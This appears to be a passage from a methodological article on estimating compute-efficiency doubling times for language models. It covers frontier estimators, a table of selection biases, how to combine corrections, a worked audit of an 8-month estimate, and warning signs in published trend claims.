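Data envelopment analysis, a fragile method that researchers have already applied to AI, draws a frontier around the best observations and scores the others by their distance from it. *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (2022) applied it to 14 language models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) used it to compare price and quality for 318 models and found only two on the frontier, both from one vendor charging $0.01 per million tokens. By that standard, the typical model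 cost 11.5 times as much as it should have. A temporary discount by that vendor could therefore have changed the scores of hundreds of models.

**Quantile regression** fits a curve that a chosen share of models should fall below. Koenker and Bassett introduced it in 1978. For the 98th percentile, a model above the curve adds 49 times as much to the fitting error as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

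*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* used this method to relate benchmark scores to training compute. One variant of a small Llama model scored 0.83 on a reasoning test and 0.48 on difficult mathematics problems, while the next-best variants scored 0.36 and 0.08. The top variant's name includes "Benchmaxx", and overfitting to the tests is a plausible explanation for its high scores. This variant would have raised a line drawn through the best scores, but it can have little effect on a 98th-percentile curve.

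The study fitted curves to models from one period and tested them on the next, between mid-2024 and March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the old curve was within two percentage points of the 98% target. On the mathematics benchmark, the curve kept rising. Analysts could convert such a rise into an efficiency gain by measuring how much less compute the later curve requires for the same score.

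Adding more models of the same kind does not systematically move a quantile, but changing the mix of models does. If 50 weak models join a sample of 50 strong ones, the new 98th percentile is roughly the old 96th. The method also needs many models, because with only eight the 98th percentile is practically the maximum.

**Stochastic frontier analysis** tries to separate wasted compute from measurement error. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt published an early version in 1977. For AI models, the equation could be

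ln C = f(score, date) + v + u

where C is training compute and f is the least compute that the best methods require. The term v is random error in the compute estimate and can be positive or negative. The term u is waste and cannot be below zero. Waste stretches the data in one direction, and the method uses this lopsidedness to tell the two apart.

The analyst must assume a distribution for the error v, usually normal, and one for the waste u, usually half-normal. Both assumptions are open to doubt for AI data. Estimates of compute may err in the same direction for a whole group of secretive companies, and an entry bar removes many of the most wasteful models, though the method relies on the long tail they form. No published work seems to apply the method to the training compute of language models. The nearest may be *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which cites the 1977 paper and proposes an economic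 framework for evaluating language models.

**The order-m frontier** deals most directly with growth in the number of models. Cazals, Florens and Simar (2001), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, proposed it in a working paper, and the final article appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2002. Instead of the least compute among all models that reached a score y, it uses the expected least compute among m of them drawn at random:

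φₘ(y) = E[min(X₁, …, Xₘ) | Y ≥ y]

X is a model's compute and Y is its score. Each point on the frontier is the best score among the same number of models, whether the dataset contains ten or a thousand.

Suppose five models reached a score using 1, 4, 6, 10 and 20 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ordinary frontier is at 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the order-3 frontier is at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a mistake makes the lowest figure ten times too small, the ordinary frontier falls by 90%, but the order-3 frontier falls by only 13%.

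Cazals and colleagues applied the method to the labour costs of about 10,000 French post offices. With m set to 30, 27% of the offices had lower costs than the frontier. With m set to 50, about 10% did, and they recommended checking these offices for errors. They also suggested trying several values of m. Values of 3, 5 and 10 would be reasonable for small AI datasets.

The standard estimator for order-m frontiers draws with replacement, so it can pick the same model twice, which matters in small samples. In the earlier case, compute varies by half an order of magnitude, methods do not improve, and the number of models rises from 5 to 50. The ordinary frontier falls 3.5-fold. An order-5 frontier still falls about 1.3-fold, because repeated draws are more common among five models than among 50. Drawing without replacement removes this false gain.

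An analyst should also compare models released in the same period. If the draw includes models from every period, the old ones make recent progress look smaller. Cazals and colleagues describe a way to condition the frontier on an outside variable, which could be the release date, but this requires more data. It also does not correct for changes in the kinds of developers that enter the sample. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this method on AI models.

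### The direction of each effect

In this table, "too fast" means the fitted doubling time is shorter than the true one. Some effects change direction depending on the condition, and others appear in only one kind of fit.

| Selection effect | Condition | All-model fit | Frontier fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage broadens | Early models are efficient landmarks and later ones are ordinary | Too slow | No direct effect |
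| Coverage narrows | Early models are ordinary and later ones are unusually efficient | Too fast | No direct effect |
| Wasteful early models survive | People remember them for their size | Too fast | Too fast |
| Papers report the best run | The number of tries per paper grows | Too fast | Too fast |
| Old models have poor tuning | Later models have better tuning | Too fast | Too fast |
| Weak baselines enter the data | They carry recent dates | Too slow | Usually none |
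| More models reach the level | Compute varies between models | None | Too fast |
| Compute estimates contain errors | The errors are random | Too fast | Too fast if the last model's figure is too low, too slow if the first one's is |
| Compute depends on quality | Better developers use less compute | Too fast | No direct effect |
| Compute depends on quality | Better developers use more compute | Too slow | No direct effect |
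| Entry bar stays fixed | Data are roughly normal | About right | None for levels above the bar |
| Entry bar rises | Better models are likelier to enter | Too fast | Too slow once the bar passes the level |
| Entry bar falls | Weaker models enter over time | Too slow | Too fast for levels below the original bar |
| Efficient closed models are missing | They appeared early | Too fast | Too fast |
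| Efficient closed or distilled models are missing | They appeared late | Too slow | Too slow |
| Developers abandon an old level | They aim only for higher scores | None | Too slow |

An entry bar can affect the two fits in opposite ways. A rising bar excludes later models that reach an old capability level with little compute, so a frontier misses some progress. When the bar falls, the first model recorded as reaching a low level may far exceed it, which makes the starting compute too high.

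### Adding corrections together

Corrections for selection can be added together as growth rates, but not as doubling times. A doubling time of 8.4 months is 12/8.4 = 1.43 doublings a year. If selection raised the measured rate by 0.3 doublings a year, the true rate is 1.13, or one doubling every 10.6 months. If selection lowered it by 0.3, the true rate is 1.73, or one doubling every 6.9 months.

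When both errors are present, they cancel, and the original 8.4 months is correct. Adding the changes in months would instead give about 9 months. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues added their separate growth rates for parameters and data.

A false F-fold gain over T years adds log₂(F)/T doublings to the yearly growth rate, so a false 2.6-fold gain over ten years adds 0.14 doublings a year.

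The error that arises when compute depends on quality grows with the rate. An analyst should therefore correct for it first, using Whitfill's relation between fitted and true rates, and then add or subtract the remaining effects.

Subtracting the same error twice is a more serious danger. This happens when an analyst corrects for both a rising entry bar and the negative relation between compute and quality that the bar creates. Suppose the fitted rate is 1.43 doublings a year, the bar rises by three doublings of effective compute a year, and selection shrinks the fitted effect of compute to 0.9 of its true size. The correction is 0.33 doublings a year, which gives a doubling time of 11.0 months. Subtracting another 0.33 for the relation between compute and quality would wrongly raise it to 15.8 months.

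The corrections for poor tuning of old models and for growth in the number of tries also overlap, since early researchers may have tuned badly because they tried few settings. An analyst should use only the correction with better evidence.

### A worked audit

Suppose a study fits a trend to all the models in a dataset covering 2016 to 2024 and reports a doubling time of 8.0 months, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 10.4. This is 1.50 doublings a year, plus or minus 0.35.

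The study included language models only if their training compute was known and their perplexity was within 10% of the record at the time. The result therefore describes near-record models, not typical ones, and cannot show how little compute followers needed to match an old capability. The threshold also became stricter each year as the record improved.

**The effect of compute.** The regression gives a scaling exponent of 0.050. The auditor finds three model families in the data and gets exponents of 0.050, 0.056 and 0.063 from them. If selection explains the difference, r (Whitfill's measure of how quality changes with compute) is between 0 and about −0.2. Compute in the dataset grew fourfold a year, or by two doublings. With r at −0.1, the correction is

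(1.50 + 2) × (−0.1) = −0.35

It ranges from 0 to −0.70. The rising bar is a likely cause of the negative r, so the auditor makes no separate correction for it.

**The reported runs.** Papers tried about 10 settings in 2016 and 100 in 2024. The auditor assumes the standard deviation between settings was between 0 and 3% of the loss, which implies a false gain of 0 to 0.10 doublings a year. The central correction is −0.05 doublings a year.

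**The missing models.** The study's log shows that half of the eligible models had usable compute figures in 2016, but only a fifth did in 2024. The value of λ rises from 0.80 to 1.40. The auditor takes a standard deviation of 2.1 doublings for algorithm quality, based on the 41-fold spread found by Mertens and colleagues, and allows ρ to be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. The change in average quality is then at most

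0.3 × 2.1 × 0.60 ≈ 0.38 doublings

Over eight years, that is only 0.05 a year. Its direction is unknown because the undocumented models could be secret successes or obscure failures, so the central estimate of the correction is zero.

| Source of error | Correction, in doublings a year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 0 | ±0.31 |
| Relation between compute and quality, including the rising bar | −0.35 | ±0.35 |
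| Growing number of tries | −0.05 | ±0.05 |
| Missing compute figures | 0 | ±0.05 |
| Combined | −0.40 | ±0.47 |

The sampling error shrinks from 0.35 to 0.31 because correcting for r multiplies the fitted rate by 0.9. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. This assumes that the errors are independent and that each range is roughly equivalent to a 95% interval, which is partly a matter of judgement.

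The corrected rate is 1.10 doublings a year (range 0.63 to 1.57), or a doubling time of 10.9 months (range 7.6 to 19). If every error pointed in the same direction, the doubling time could be as short as 6.5 months or as long as 35.

A fair report would give the original and corrected results together: "After allowing for selection, compute efficiency among near-record language models from 2016 to 2024 doubled about every 11 months (range 7.6 to 19). The uncorrected estimate was 8.0 months (6.5 to 10.4)." It should also list the assumed ranges, so that readers who disagree with one can replace it. Nearly all the added uncertainty comes from the effect of compute, so measuring that effect more accurately would reduce it more than finding the missing compute figures would.

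### Warning signs in a published estimate

A reader can check for several problems without access to the data:

- The paper has no inclusion rule, or the rule depends on fame or record scores.
- It gives the total number of models but not the number for each year, or it drops many models without giving reasons.
- The data cover less than about two years, but the paper presents the result as a long-term trend.
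- A frontier has only two or three models, or begins with one that was unusually expensive for its performance.
- Removing one model, or moving the capability level slightly, changes the result several-fold.
- The fitted effect of compute is far from what controlled experiments found, and the paper does not explain why.
- The robustness checks all reuse the same models, so they cannot reveal what is missing.
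- The interval covers only sampling error, although the text admits that selection is a problem. Heckman described this habit in 1977, when economists commonly ignored selection in their calculations and mentioned it only as a caveat.
- The paper measures price or parameter count but describes the result as a gain in training efficiency.
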